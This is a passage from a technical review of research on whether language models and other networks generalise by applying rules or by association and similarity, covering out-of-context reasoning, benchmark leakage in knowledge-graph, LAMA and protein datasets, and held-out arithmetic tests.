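It is unclear why one familiar fact makes such a difference. Balesni and colleagues suspect that a model learns "Hay" in one form, as the answer to the question about Russ, but needs it in another form to look up a birthplace. *The Reversal Curse* offered a similar explanation for failures to reverse facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites related evidence from other two-step studies, in which the model found the connecting entity but its higher layers often did not use it. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis doesn't explain the success with mixed facts. Pretraining may have made "Scala" usable in both forms, but they leave this question to future work.

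### A push towards a familiar concept

Experiments by Treutlein and colleagues (2024) are harder to explain by words that occur together. In one, a model learns the distances and directions between a city with a code name, such as "City 12345", and other cities picked at random from around the world. It can then name the real city and answer questions about it. In another, the model sees only inputs and outputs of a function with a code name and can then describe the function in words. No single training example contains enough information to identify the city or the function. Since the other cities are random, their names alone don't indicate which city is hidden either.

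Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on these tasks with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They measured how the additional weights changed the model's internal activity at 40 points in two texts, one from the training data and one an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The changes nearly always lay along a single line, so fine-tuning had in effect produced a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's activity.

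Training such a vector directly worked at least as well as LoRA on all the tasks except those with a hidden trigger, where both methods failed. For the coded cities and functions, Wang and colleagues added the vector only at the code name. They propose that the model already represents the relevant concept, such as Tokyo, and that the vector pushes the model's activity towards that concept. Existing parts of the model can then answer questions about Tokyo without further training.

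If this is right, gradient descent combines the distances during training, by adjusting the vector until it fits all the examples, and the model doesn't combine them when it answers. The result therefore counts against an explanation based only on which words occur together. But it gives little support to the idea that the model reasons through its training documents when it answers, because it then needs only a link from the code name to a familiar concept.

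The learned vector differed greatly from the one obtained by subtracting the model's activity for "City 12345" from its activity for the real name, and repeated training runs produced different vectors. Fine-tuning every layer had almost no success on the coded cities and functions, so the single-layer results may not represent ordinary fine-tuning.

A push towards a general concept could also explain some conclusions that don't follow from the training data. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned to give 19th-century names for birds and then behaved more generally as if it were in the 19th century. The old names are associated with that period, but they don't imply that the model is in it.

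Wang and colleagues did not test the Pangolin facts. A push from "Pangolin" towards German would explain why a model answers in German when the prompt names Pangolin. It is less clear how the model would learn a similar push for "Latent", because moving towards German does not make any training sentence about Latent easier to predict.

### A control that changes only the relation

A control that separates inference from association would keep the same names together and change only how they are related. Suppose Pangolin answers in German and another chatbot, Heron, answers in French. In the training text, Latent makes Pangolin and reviewed Heron, while a second company, Orbit, makes Heron and reviewed Pangolin. Every statement has the same number of paraphrases, so each company is mentioned equally often with each chatbot.

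| Explanation | Reply as Latent's AI | Reply as Orbit's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inference from "makes" | German | French |
| Association between names | Either language, equally often | Either language, equally often |
| General preference for German | German | German |

Real results would probably be mixed. If Latent's AI answered in German 60% of the time and in French 20%, and Orbit's AI did the reverse, the 40-point difference would measure how much the relation mattered. Researchers could also compare the probabilities of German and French replies.

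One associative cue would remain, because "Latent's AI" resembles "Latent makes" more closely than "Latent reviewed". Tripling the number of reviews would work against this cue. Association between names would then favour French for Latent's AI, although the correct answer would still be German.

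## Older benchmarks rebuilt without similar or overlapping items

Experiments with invented facts let researchers control which entities a model can associate. Benchmarks about real words, people and proteins don't allow this, and several were widely used before anyone measured how much their test questions overlapped with the training data. Researchers have since rebuilt some of them without the overlap and compared the scores.

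They found several kinds of overlap. Suppose a test question is "eagles are a type of ...?" and the answer is "raptor". If the training data includes "raptors include eagles", the model has already seen the pair in reverse order. If "raptor" is the answer to most training questions about types, a model can give it without using the word "eagles". And if the training data includes "hawks are a type of raptor", a model can carry the answer over from hawks to eagles because the two are similar. Removing one of these cues can leave the others in place.

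### Facts that the training data repeats in reverse

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Ludwig van Beethoven, profession, composer). To test a model on link prediction, researchers hold back some triples, train the model on the rest and ask it to complete queries such as (Ludwig van Beethoven, profession, ?) by ranking every entity in the graph. Most models learn a vector for each entity and relation and use these vectors to score each triple. For years, nearly all studies used the data sets FB15k, from a general collection of facts called Freebase, and WN18, from the word database WordNet.

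In *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017) credit Toutanova and Chen with noticing in 2015 that many test facts in FB15k and WN18 were training facts in reverse. For example, a test question in WN18 might require a narrower term for "feline" when the training data already gives "feline" as the broader term for "cat". In *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, Akrami, Saeef and colleagues (2020) found that 70% of the test facts in FB15k and 93% of those in WN18 had a reversed copy in the training data.

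To measure how much this cue helped, Dettmers and colleagues wrote a simple program that only looks up reversed facts. It treats two relations as inverses if the facts of one nearly always have reversed partners under the other. The required share is 0.99 − (f_v + f_t), where f_v and f_t are the fractions of the data held back for validation and testing. The subtraction allows for partners missing from the training data because they were held back. For WN18, the threshold is about 92%. If the program finds a reversed match for a test question, it puts the match at the top of its ranking. Otherwise it gives the right answer a random rank.

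The program ranked the right answer first for 95.3% of the questions in WN18 and 65.8% of those in FB15k. ConvE, the neural network that Dettmers and colleagues introduced in the same paper, did so for 93.5% and 55.8%. But ConvE did better on FB15k when the right answer only had to be among the top ten, scoring 83.1% to the program's 66.0%. ConvE had therefore learned something about FB15k besides the reversals, although the benchmark's usual scores didn't measure how much.

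Toutanova and Chen built a replacement, FB15k-237, by keeping only one relation from each inverse pair. Dettmers and colleagues applied the same procedure to WN18 to create WN18RR. On FB15k-237, the lookup program ranks the right answer first only 0.7% of the time. The right answer's average rank is 7,030 among about 14,500 entities, close to what random ranking would give. ConvE's score falls to 23.7%.

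WN18RR is less successful. It was meant to prevent programs from scoring well by copying reversed facts, but the lookup program, which does only that, still scores 35%, compared with 40% for ConvE, a trained network. Dettmers and colleagues explain that the procedure left in some symmetric relations, such as "similar to", which hold in both directions under a single name.

Researchers who ran reversal tests on language models hoped to find the rule that turns "eagles are a type of raptor" into "raptors include eagles". In these knowledge-graph benchmarks, the same step counts as a leak. Akrami and colleagues explain that when Freebase received a new fact of this kind, it stored the reverse at the same time, so nobody would need to predict one from the other. A model that scores high on WN18 may be able to reverse facts, but it can't necessarily fill real gaps in a knowledge graph.

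Some models could get the reversals right without representing the direction of a relation at all. DistMult, a simple model from 2015, scores a triple by multiplying three vectors number by number and adding up the products:

score(h, r, t) = h₁r₁t₁ + h₂r₂t₂ + …

Swapping the head h and the tail t doesn't change the sum, so DistMult gives "feline is the broader term for cat" the same score as "cat is the broader term for feline". If training also gives the relations "broader term" and "narrower term" similar vectors, every reversed fact gets a high score, whether it is true or false. This is an associative cue in the strict sense, because it links two words regardless of how they are related.

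DistMult's results on WN18 fit this description. It ranked the right answer in the top three 91.4% of the time but first only 72.8% of the time, as we would expect if it often couldn't tell the broader term from the narrower one. ComplEx, an extension of DistMult that can represent a relation's direction, scored 93.6% on both measures.

The rebuilt data also changed which models scored best. On FB15k, ComplEx had the right answer in its top ten for 83.2% of questions and TransE, an older model, for 62.4%. On FB15k-237, Akrami and colleagues report 42.3% for ComplEx and 47.5% for TransE. Part of the apparently steady progress since TransE came from models getting better at exploiting reversed facts.

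Checking a data set for one kind of duplicate can miss another. Dettmers and colleagues recommended a third data set, YAGO3-10, on which their lookup program scored about 1%. Akrami and colleagues then found that more than 63% of its test facts use two largely duplicate relations, "is affiliated to" and "plays for". The lookup program couldn't detect these copies because they list the two entities in the same order as the originals. The model RotatE had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.612 on these two relations and 0.304 on the others. This measure is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so a model scores 1 if it always ranks the right answer first and 0.5 if it always ranks it second.

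### People and answers that appear together

Reversed copies are harder to find in a language model's training text than in a list of triples. Yang and colleagues instead removed two-step questions whose first entity and answer appear in the same document, and called the remaining set SOCRATES. They scored a model only on questions for which it knew both single facts. They also dropped a question if the model still got it right when "the person" replaced a name such as "Scarlett Johansson" in the prompt, because the model may then have been naming a popular answer.

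For comparison, Yang and colleagues built a second data set with almost the same mix of question types but none of these precautions. Averaged across models, scores on it were about three times as high. Matching the question types makes this a fairer comparison than most, but the second data set's scoring was also looser, accepting lucky guesses and answers in which the model had written out the intermediate step. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gap comes from people and answers that appear together.

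On SOCRATES itself, scores depended heavily on what connects the two facts. GPT-4o answered 84.5% of questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82.6% when the link was a country, as in asking for the national anthem of the country where a university is located. They scored 5.7% and 6.7% when the link was a year. Both models date from 2024, so these figures don't show what current language models can do.

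Yang and colleagues speculate that models do well on countries because facts about a country appear together more often in training data. Their filter removes direct links between the university and the anthem, but leaves the links from the university to the country and from the country to the anthem. A model could follow this chain of associations without using the relations in the question. The chain would be weaker for a year, because a year connects thousands of people with thousands of events.

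The best evidence that direct links aren't necessary comes from OLMo 7B, an open model whose entire training data Yang and colleagues could search. They found 110 questions for which the model recalled both single facts at some point in training and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point, and in 12 of these cases it had learned the single facts first. None of the people or institutions in these questions had ever appeared in the same training sequence as the answer, so direct co-occurrence can't explain the correct answers, though there are few of them.

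### Answers that are right for almost everything

A model can also score well by largely ignoring the entity in the question. Researchers train classifiers to decide whether the second of two words names a category that includes the first. According to *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016), a classifier trained on the true pairs dog–animal, cat–animal and cow–animal may learn only that "animal" is a typical category name. It will then accept any new pair ending in "animal", including rose–animal.

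The false pairs in the test determine how much this habit raises the score. If they are random combinations such as rose–bicycle, the classifier can reject them all because "bicycle" isn't a typical category name, so it gets every question right without comparing the two words. If half of the pairs that end in "animal" are false, it does no better than chance on those pairs.

Levy and colleagues described this problem in 2015 and called it lexical memorisation. To prevent it, they divided the vocabulary so that no word appears in both the training and test pairs. This split discards every pair whose two words fall on different sides. In *Improving Hypernymy Detection*, it reduced a data set from 70,679 pairs to 28,295 and the training portion from 49,475 to 20,335. A classifier trained on the smaller set might do worse for lack of examples, even if it had never relied on typical category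 names.

The split also allows similar words to appear across training and test, since it only excludes repeated ones. If "animal" appears only in training and "creature" only in the test, a classifier that represents words as vectors may still treat "creature" as a typical category name because it resembles "animal".

Some researchers doubt that the habit is always a fault. *Improving Hypernymy Detection* defends ordinary random splits on the grounds that it is useful to know that "animal" often names a category. *HyperLex* (2016), another data set of word categories, reports the related argument that everyday reasoning usually involves new combinations of familiar words, which a random split reproduces better than a test made up entirely of unfamiliar words. This argument is sound if the aim is to predict everyday performance, but it doesn't help show whether a classifier compares the two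 words.

Guessing popular answers still scores fairly well on FB15k-237, even though the reversed facts were removed. Safavi and Koutra (2020), in *CoDEx*, answered its questions with a frequency count. For each relation, they ranked the possible answers by how often they appear with that relation in the training data, leaving out those already stated for the entity. For a person's gender, for instance, the most common answer is "male", which makes up 78% of the answers in the data set. The count reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.236, compared with 0.356 for the best trained model they tested. It therefore reached about two-thirds of the best score using no information about the entity except which answers were already stated for it.

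That list can be a strong cue by itself. One relation in FB15k-237 connects every travel destination with the same 12 months. If the training data gives 11 of them for a destination, only one month is left as a possible answer.

Safavi and Koutra built new data sets in which such relations are rare. On the medium-sized one, CoDEx-M, the frequency count scored 0.135 and the best trained model scored 0.337. The trained models score nearly the same on both benchmarks, but popularity alone accounts for much less of the score on CoDEx-M.

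Biologists have found an equivalent cue in tests of whether two proteins interact. Reported accuracies for neural networks that predict this from amino acid sequences are typically 95–99%, although interactions depend on three-dimensional shapes that are hard to work out from a sequence. Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024) tested six such networks on seven widely used data sets in *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*. In some of the data sets, most proteins appear only in interacting pairs or only in non-interacting ones, so a network can learn a label for each protein instead of comparing the two.

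Bernett and colleagues calculated how accurate a network could be by relying on this verdict. In one data set, HUANG, it is available for 87% of the interacting test pairs and 86% of the others. A network that used it whenever possible and guessed on the rest would score about 93% (0.865 + 0.135 × 1/2). The median accuracy reported in earlier studies on HUANG was 98%.

They then shuffled the interactions in the training data so that each protein kept roughly the same number of partners but the partners were random. Performance on real test pairs fell only slightly. Since the shuffled data contain no information about which proteins fit together, the number of partners must be enough to produce most of the score. Networks trained on real interactions may not depend on partner counts to the same extent, because they might learn something better that answers the same questions.

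### Names and molecules that resemble each other

Similarity between entities is the hardest cue to remove cleanly. LAMA tests a model's factual knowledge by having it fill in a missing word, as in "The native language of Jean Marais is ___". In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) noticed that BERT often based its answer on how the name sounded. Asked about five French-speaking actors, it gave the right language only for Marais. It answered Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi and Spanish for Sylvia Lopez.

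Poerner and colleagues removed the questions with helpful names in two steps. They first deleted questions whose answer is part of the name, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat", which removed 12% of all questions. For questions about people's languages, nationalities and places of birth or death, they then prompted BERT to predict where the person's first name and last name are common. If the right answer was among BERT's top three predictions for either name, they deleted the question. This second step removed 58% of the questions about native languages. They called the remaining set LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names".

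The smaller version of BERT answered 29.2% of the questions in LAMA correctly, but only 20.2% of those in LAMA-UHN. Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT that has no access to the spelling of a person's name, because it receives a single vector in place of the written name. Its score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2% after the deletions. If the remaining questions were much harder in general, for example because they concern less famous people, this model's score should have dropped sharply too.

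The check is imperfect because BERT's own associations determined which questions to delete. Some of the deleted questions must concern people such as Marais, whose language BERT may have both known and been able to guess. Deleting them lowers BERT's score for reasons that don't apply to the other model.

The model without names may also have relied on a different associative cue. Its vectors come from Wikipedia2Vec, which learns to predict the words and links connected with each Wikipedia page. People with similar pages get similar vectors, so the vectors for all five actors are probably close to those of other figures from French cinema. The model predicted "French" for all five. Poerner and colleagues take this kind of result as a sign of factual knowledge, but guessing from similar people would produce the same answers. LAMA-UHN was designed to remove only similarity between names, so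 similarity between careers can remain.

Names also affected the scores of later models with extra factual training. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) lists six such models that researchers tested on both versions of LAMA's largest set of facts about entities. All six scored lower on the version without helpful names, by 6 to 9 percentage points.

Bernett and colleagues reduced similarity by dividing all human and yeast proteins into two groups, with the sequences in one group as different as possible from those in the other. They trained the networks on pairs within one group and tested them on pairs within the other. Every network's accuracy fell to chance. Bernett and colleagues conclude that similarity and the number of partners a protein has are the only useful features these networks learn.

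The split can't show whether partner counts or similar sequences matter more, because it keeps every test protein out of training, which removes both cues. The conclusion that the network learned nothing about binding also goes a little too far, since a network could have learned how one group of proteins binds and still fail on a group that binds in other ways.

Newer models do better than chance on this kind of test. Bernett and colleagues released a data set with no shared proteins and minimal similarity between training and test. *PLM-interact* (2025) reports that the model of the same name and a competitor, TUnA, both reach an AUROC of 0.70 on it. This means that the model scores a random interacting pair above a random non-interacting pair 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models can therefore answer the questions to some extent without close relatives in the training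 data, but they do far worse than the older accuracies of 95–99% suggested.

Drug researchers face the same problem when they predict how strongly a small molecule, called a ligand, binds to a protein. They usually train models on PDBbind, a database of protein–ligand complexes, and often test them on its core set, which *GRIPHIN* (2026) describes as 290 complexes with only 58 proteins. *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* (2025) introduces a cleaned training set, PDBbind CleanSplit. The paper compares the structures of the complexes, removes the overlap between training and test data, and thins out near-duplicates within the training data. The performance of leading models dropped "substantially" when they were retrained on CleanSplit.

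Their own network kept a high score. Like the result for the BERT version without names, this suggests that cleaning hadn't made the test impossible. But the network also uses knowledge from language models trained earlier on other data. If that data included relatives of the test proteins, the network could still have relied on some similarity to them. Thinning out the training set also makes it harder to attribute the other models' lower scores to the test overlap alone.

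Two complexes can be similar by one measure and different by another, so the choice of measure determines what a cleaned data set excludes. *Leak Proof PDBBind* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) splits the PDBBind database by both sequence and structural similarity, and adds a new test set of complexes deposited since 2020. A recent deposit date doesn't by itself rule out overlap, because a new complex can closely resemble an old one.

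*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (2026) examines the usual similarity thresholds for testing models that predict how a protein and its ligand fit together. Researchers often treat a test protein as new if its sequence is less than 40% identical to any in the training set. The study found that many proteins that pass this test still share their shape, binding site and way of binding with a training protein. A threshold on the chemical similarity of ligands, which researchers used to validate AlphaFold 3, had a similar weakness. Text filters also miss paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues found that standard filters missed most of the semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training text.

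### Plausible wrong answers

Safavi and Koutra also studied the effect of changing only the wrong answers. In this task, a model labels statements as true or false. A knowledge graph contains no false statements, so researchers must make them up, usually by replacing the tail of a true triple with a random entity. This can produce absurd statements, such as one that gives Chopin's occupation as Lesotho.

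Safavi and Koutra compared this method with two others. In one, they chose the replacement according to how often each entity appears as a tail, so that the false statements contained popular answers too. In the other, they collected wrong answers that trained models had ranked in their top ten, kept those of the right type, and checked by hand that they were false. One of these hard negatives is the statement that Chopin was a conductor.

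On CoDEx-M, the five models tested were right about 98–99% of the time with random replacements, 92–93% with popular replacements and 80–83% with hard negatives. The first drop, of about 5 percentage points, comes from removing the difference in popularity between true and false answers. The second, of about 10 to 13 points, comes from using wrong answers that are also plausible for the particular entity. Researchers who tested only with random replacements would have preferred TransE, which had the highest accuracy on that test but the lowest with hard negatives.

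This method differs from choosing same-branch distractors, because Safavi and Koutra selected the hard negatives from mistakes made by the same five types of model. Any model will do worse on its own mistakes, however it reaches its answers, so the size of the drop exaggerates how much these models depended on implausible wrong answers. A type of model that wasn't used in the selection would give a fairer estimate.

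### Scores before and after

The table shows the main scores. For WN18, FB15k and LAMA, the score is the share of questions where the model's first answer was right. For CoDEx-M and the proteins, it is the share of yes-or-no decisions the model got right, so guessing would give 50%.

| Audit | Cue reduced | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dettmers and colleagues, WN18 | Reversed facts | Lookup program | 95.3% | 35% |
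| | | ConvE | 93.5% | 40% |
| Dettmers and colleagues, FB15k | Reversed facts | Lookup program | 65.8% | 0.7% |
| | | ConvE | 55.8% | 23.7% |
| Yang and colleagues, two-step questions | Co-occurrence, popular answers and written-out steps | Average of several models | About 3 times the later score | 1 |
| Poerner and colleagues, LAMA | Similar names | BERT, smaller version | 29.2% | 20.2% |
| | | The same with vectors for names | 29.1% | 28.2% |
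| Safavi and Koutra, CoDEx-M | Implausible wrong answers | ConvE | 97.9% | 82.6% |
| Bernett and colleagues, proteins | Similar sequences and repeated proteins | Deep networks | 95–99% as published | About 50% |

The drops in score on rebuilt benchmarks measure different things, and none is a direct estimate of how often a model used the cue. Rebuilding a benchmark usually changes the training data as well as the test. Models trained on FB15k-237, for example, have less to learn from than models trained on FB15k, because it has 272,115 training facts instead of 483,142.

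Results from Akrami and colleagues suggest that such overlap could affect scores. They sorted the relations in the original FB15k into groups and calculated ConvE's mean reciprocal rank for each. It was 0.72 for relations with a reverse, 0.948 for duplicate relations, and 0.881 for relations that connect every entity in one set with every entity in another, such as sports teams and playing positions. It was 0.444 for the remaining relations.

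If removing easy questions were the only change in FB15k-237, we might expect ConvE to score about 0.44, but Dettmers and colleagues measured 0.325. The extra loss could come from the smaller training set, or from facts that were easy only because of their reversed partners and are unusually hard without them. The two benchmarks contain different questions, so we can't tell from their scores which explanation is right.

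Rebuilding a benchmark can also introduce new faults. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020) notes that WN18RR's test set includes 212 entities that never occur in its training data. No model could reasonably predict the facts about them, which make up about 6.7% of the test. These facts are too few to explain ConvE's fall of more than 50 percentage points, but they lower the highest score that any method could realistically reach.

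The mix of questions has a much larger effect in SOCRATES, where the co-occurrence filter left only 166 questions that go through a country and 6,975 that go through a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall score of 8.4% therefore almost entirely reflects its performance on the year questions. If the questions had been split evenly between the two types, the model would have scored about 45%.

Even a method that uses only explicit rules can score much lower on a rebuilt benchmark. Akrami and colleagues tested AMIE, which searches a knowledge graph for logical patterns, such as people tending to share their parents' citizenship, and uses them to predict missing facts. Its mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.94 on WN18 to 0.357 on WN18RR, and from 0.797 on FB15k to 0.308 on FB15k-237. AMIE applied rules in both versions, but the rebuilt data sets no longer contained many of the facts that its best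 rules could predict.

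## Tests in which similarity and the rule give different answers

Some researchers leave enough training data for a model to learn the rule, including the facts the rule needs, then ask questions for which the rule and similarity give different answers. The model's mistakes are useful evidence because we can check whether similarity predicts them.

### Sums with no close neighbours

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, applied this idea to arithmetic. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on sums of two numbers between 0 and 99. They left out the 441 sums in which both numbers were from 40 to 60, and tested the model on those. The training data still contained over 95% of all the sums and included every number from 40 to 60. For example, the model saw 47 + 12 and 3 + 48 but not 47 + 48.

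A model that has learned to add should answer the missing sums as accurately as the others, whereas one that relies on similar sums should do well near the edge of the square, where it has seen close neighbours, and badly in the middle. GPT-2 did well near the edge and badly in the middle.

Lack of data can't explain the hole, because when Hu and colleagues chose the test sums at random, GPT-2 got all of them right after training on only 70% of the data. A random test sum nearly always has close neighbours in the training data, so this perfect score is weak evidence that the model had learned to add.

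Holes also appeared in the other four tasks: addition in base 9, addition modulo 113 (where the count returns to 0 after 112), the formula a + 2b + 3, and a word problem about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits. Neither moving the square nor balancing how often each number appeared in training removed the holes, but shrinking the square's side from 20 to 10 did. At that size, no missing sum was more than six steps from a trained one, and GPT-2 answered all the missing sums correctly.

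Hu and colleagues then trained the model to add digit by digit, writing out each step. The hole changed into triangles that match particular steps. To compute 47 + 48, the model adds 7 and 8, carries 1, then needs 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column. That step is needed only when both numbers are in the forties, and all such pairs were inside the square. The model failed on these sums but got 42 + 43 right, because it could learn 4 + 4 from other sums.

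They take the triangles as evidence that the model only repeats steps it has seen. But they also define a rule-based model as one that needs a finite set of basic steps, which a training set of reasonable size can cover. Column addition has 200 such steps, one for each pair of digits with or without a carry. A model that performs most of these steps correctly and fails on the few whose training data the square removed fits this definition fairly well, because it is using column addition with some steps missing.

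### Larger models and a changed network

A similar gap may explain mistakes by a larger model. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B from scratch on base-9 addition, using numbers up to 699 and leaving out a square around 350. The model correctly answered 400 + 388 = 788 but gave 500 instead of 800 for 400 + 400. The researchers suggest that the closeness of 388 and 400, which are consecutive in base 9, misled the model.

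The position of the square suggests a different reason. It contains every pair of base-9 numbers that both begin with 4, so the model never saw 4 + 4 in the leading column, though it did see 3 + 4 there. Its answer to 400 + 401 was 501, which is wrong only in the first digit. The model had apparently learned to add each column but hadn't applied what it knew about 4 + 4 in the other columns to the leading one. It was doing more than copying the answer to a nearby sum, but it still hadn't learned the general rule.

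Pretraining helped in some cases. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Llama-2-7B on base-9 addition, they found no obvious hole. But the hole returned when they replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so that 1 + 8 = 10 became B + I = BA. The rule is the same in both notations, so the model's success with digits must have depended partly on what it had learned about digits in pretraining.

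GPT-3.5 did better still, correctly answering 97.5% of the base-9 sums in a missing square, although the square made up 18.5% of the data. With a random split it scored 99.98%. Hu and colleagues take this difference as a sign of case-based reasoning and suggest that stronger models can use more distant cases. But about 87% of the sums in the square were more than ten steps from its edge. If even distant sums count as similar cases, the test can no longer distinguish relying on similarity from applying a rule with occasional mistakes.

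One remedy, rule-following fine-tuning, gives the model the rule. The prompt contains a short program for column addition, and the model learns to quote each line as it carries it out. After training on 100 sums of numbers with up to five digits, GPT-3.5 added 12-digit numbers with over 95% accuracy. Most of the remaining mistakes were slips in basic operations, such as removing two digits from a list instead of one. The method improves addition, but it doesn't show that a model can discover a rule from examples, because the researchers supply the rule.

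Small networks can discover an arithmetic rule without such help. Hu and colleagues describe two studies from 2023, one by Nanda and colleagues and one by Zhong and colleagues, which looked inside transformers trained on modular addition. These networks represented numbers as angles and added the angles. For addition modulo 59, we can picture each number as a fraction of a full turn. Then 30 + 40 is 70/59 of a turn, which ends at the same point as 11/59, so the answer is 11. The network can combine the two angles x and y using formulas such as

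cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

This method works for every pair of numbers, including pairs far from any training example. Hu and colleagues therefore repeated Zhong and colleagues' experiment with a square of pairs left out of the training data. Holes still appeared, although the new networks trained on more of the pairs than the original ones did (92% versus 80%).

The two results are compatible. Hu and colleagues trained new networks after removing the square and report only their accuracy, so we don't know whether these networks used angles at all. The experiment suggests that whether a network finds a general method depends on which examples are missing as well as how many.

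The design of the network matters too. In *FANformer*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) changed the attention layers of a transformer to also use sines and cosines computed from their input, which makes repeating patterns easier to represent. They fine-tuned the new model and OLMo-1B, an ordinary transformer of about the same size, on addition modulo 113 and on the formula a + 2b + 3. Both models learned the training problems almost perfectly. OLMo's accuracy fell to nearly zero in the middle of the missing square, while the new model's accuracy showed no obvious drop there.

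The angle method requires sines and cosines, so the success with modular addition may reflect a built-in advantage for that task. The result for a + 2b + 3 is more impressive because the formula doesn't repeat. Dong and colleagues conclude that their model is more likely to learn rules, but it could also be better at filling gaps from distant examples. Testing it with larger squares would help distinguish the two explanations.

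Hu and colleagues tested only models that are now old. Their results are useful evidence of how transformers can learn, but not of how well current models add.

### A green circle that resembles both answers

It is hard to tell how similar two sums are for a language model. A simpler test from psychology uses objects with only two features. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) adapts it for machine learning. An exemplar-based learner classifies a new object by its overall similarity to remembered examples, or exemplars. A rule-based learner uses as few features as it needs to separate the classes.

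In one illustration, green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", regardless of shape. The learner sees a few examples and then has to name a green circle.

| Condition | Training examples | Rule-based learner | Exemplar-based learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | Either answer | Either answer |
| Zero shot | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | Dax | Dax |
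| Partial exposure | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | Dax | Either answer |

The partial-exposure condition distinguishes rule-based from exemplar-based learners. Both a diamond and a circle can be a fep, so a rule-based learner concludes that shape doesn't matter and uses colour. An exemplar-based learner notices that the green circle shares its colour with the dax and its shape with one of the feps, so it has no reason to prefer either name. The purple diamond doesn't help, because it has nothing in common with the green circle.

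Dasgupta and colleagues measure exemplar bias by subtracting accuracy under partial exposure from accuracy in the zero-shot condition. A model that scores 95% in the zero-shot condition and 60% under partial exposure has a bias of 0.35. They compare the two scores because a low score under partial exposure could also mean that the model never learned to use colour, but then its zero-shot score would be low too. The cue-conflict condition tests whether the learner finds one feature easier to use than the other. People, for example, usually pay more attention to shape than to colour.

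The first test of the measure used points in a plane and models whose behaviour was already known. Logistic regression, which draws a single straight boundary, had no exemplar bias. Gaussian processes, which predict from the distance to training points, had a large bias. Neural networks fell in between, and larger networks had more bias than smaller ones.

The strength of a misleading cue doesn't fully determine its effect. In the partial-exposure data, the correlation between the irrelevant feature and the class is 0.58. Dasgupta and colleagues found that other data sets with the same correlation led to quite different guesses about the missing combination. Researchers therefore need to report which combinations of features the training data contained, as well as how strongly a cue correlates with the right answer.

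### The same test in weights and in prompts

In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) used partial exposure to compare learning in weights with learning from a prompt. They replaced colours and shapes with two strings of numbers, so that neither feature was easier to use. With A and B as the values of one feature and X and W as the values of the other, the network saw AX and AW with one label and BW with another, and was then tested on BX.

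When the examples were in the training data, the network always gave BX the label of BW, as the rule requires. When they were in the prompt, it chose the labels of AX and BW equally often. The prompt also included a third label it could have chosen, so it wasn't choosing at random. We would expect an equal split from a network that compares BX with the examples, since BX shares one feature with AX and one with BW.

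For the tests with prompts, Chan and colleagues first trained the network on sequences in which the labels changed every time, so it had to use the examples in each sequence. Because either similarity or a rule would have worked on those sequences, the preference for similarity came from the network and not from a requirement of its training.

They also gave the prompt version to a 70-billion-parameter language model, using words for colours and shapes and nonsense words as labels. This model partly followed the rule. It chose the feature that predicted the label more often than it chose that feature in a control condition where neither feature predicted the label better than the other. A model with 1 billion parameters behaved almost exactly like an exemplar-based learner. Chan and colleagues suggest that language contains many simple rules and that only larger models learn them.

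Hu and colleagues found that similar examples still improved GPT-3.5's accuracy on base-9 sums, which it could rarely solve without help. They put ten solved sums in the prompt, five chosen at random and five that differed from the test sum by a single digit. Removing the similar sums reduced accuracy more than removing the random ones in all 14 cases they analysed.

"Rule" has a narrow meaning in the finding that generalisation from weights tends to be rule-based. The network only has to learn which feature predicts the label, from many training examples. It doesn't have to combine or reverse stored facts, so the finding need not conflict with fine-tuned models' poor performance on reversals.

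A network can answer BX correctly without learning anything we would normally call a rule. Suppose it gives each feature a value and adds the two values, as in Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory. Then the scores for AX and BW must add up to the same number as the scores for AW and BX. If the network scores AX and AW as +1 and BW as −1, it must score BX as −1, the label of BW. The network needs only a separate association between each feature and the label, so the test can't rule that out, though it does rule out comparison with whole examples.

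### Which animals inherit a bird's properties

Property inheritance allows the same kind of test with real categories. If birds have a certain property, the rule extends it to penguins but not to bees. A model that relies on similarity may do the opposite, because by some measures a bee is more like a typical bird than a penguin is.

In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra asked models about an invented property, with questions of the form "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" The questions covered 44 categories and 1,281 kinds of object. Half of the 4,032 pairs combined a category with a true member, and the other half combined it with a non-member that was either among the most similar to the category or among the least similar.

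They measured similarity in two ways. One method compares the contexts in which word senses appear in text. The other relies on people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. These examples show how far similarity can depart from category membership, on a scale where higher numbers mean greater similarity:

| Category and measure | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Bird, from people's choices | Eagle 0.95, pelican 0.90, penguin 0.82 | Bee 0.92, gazelle 0.87, cabinet 0.08 |
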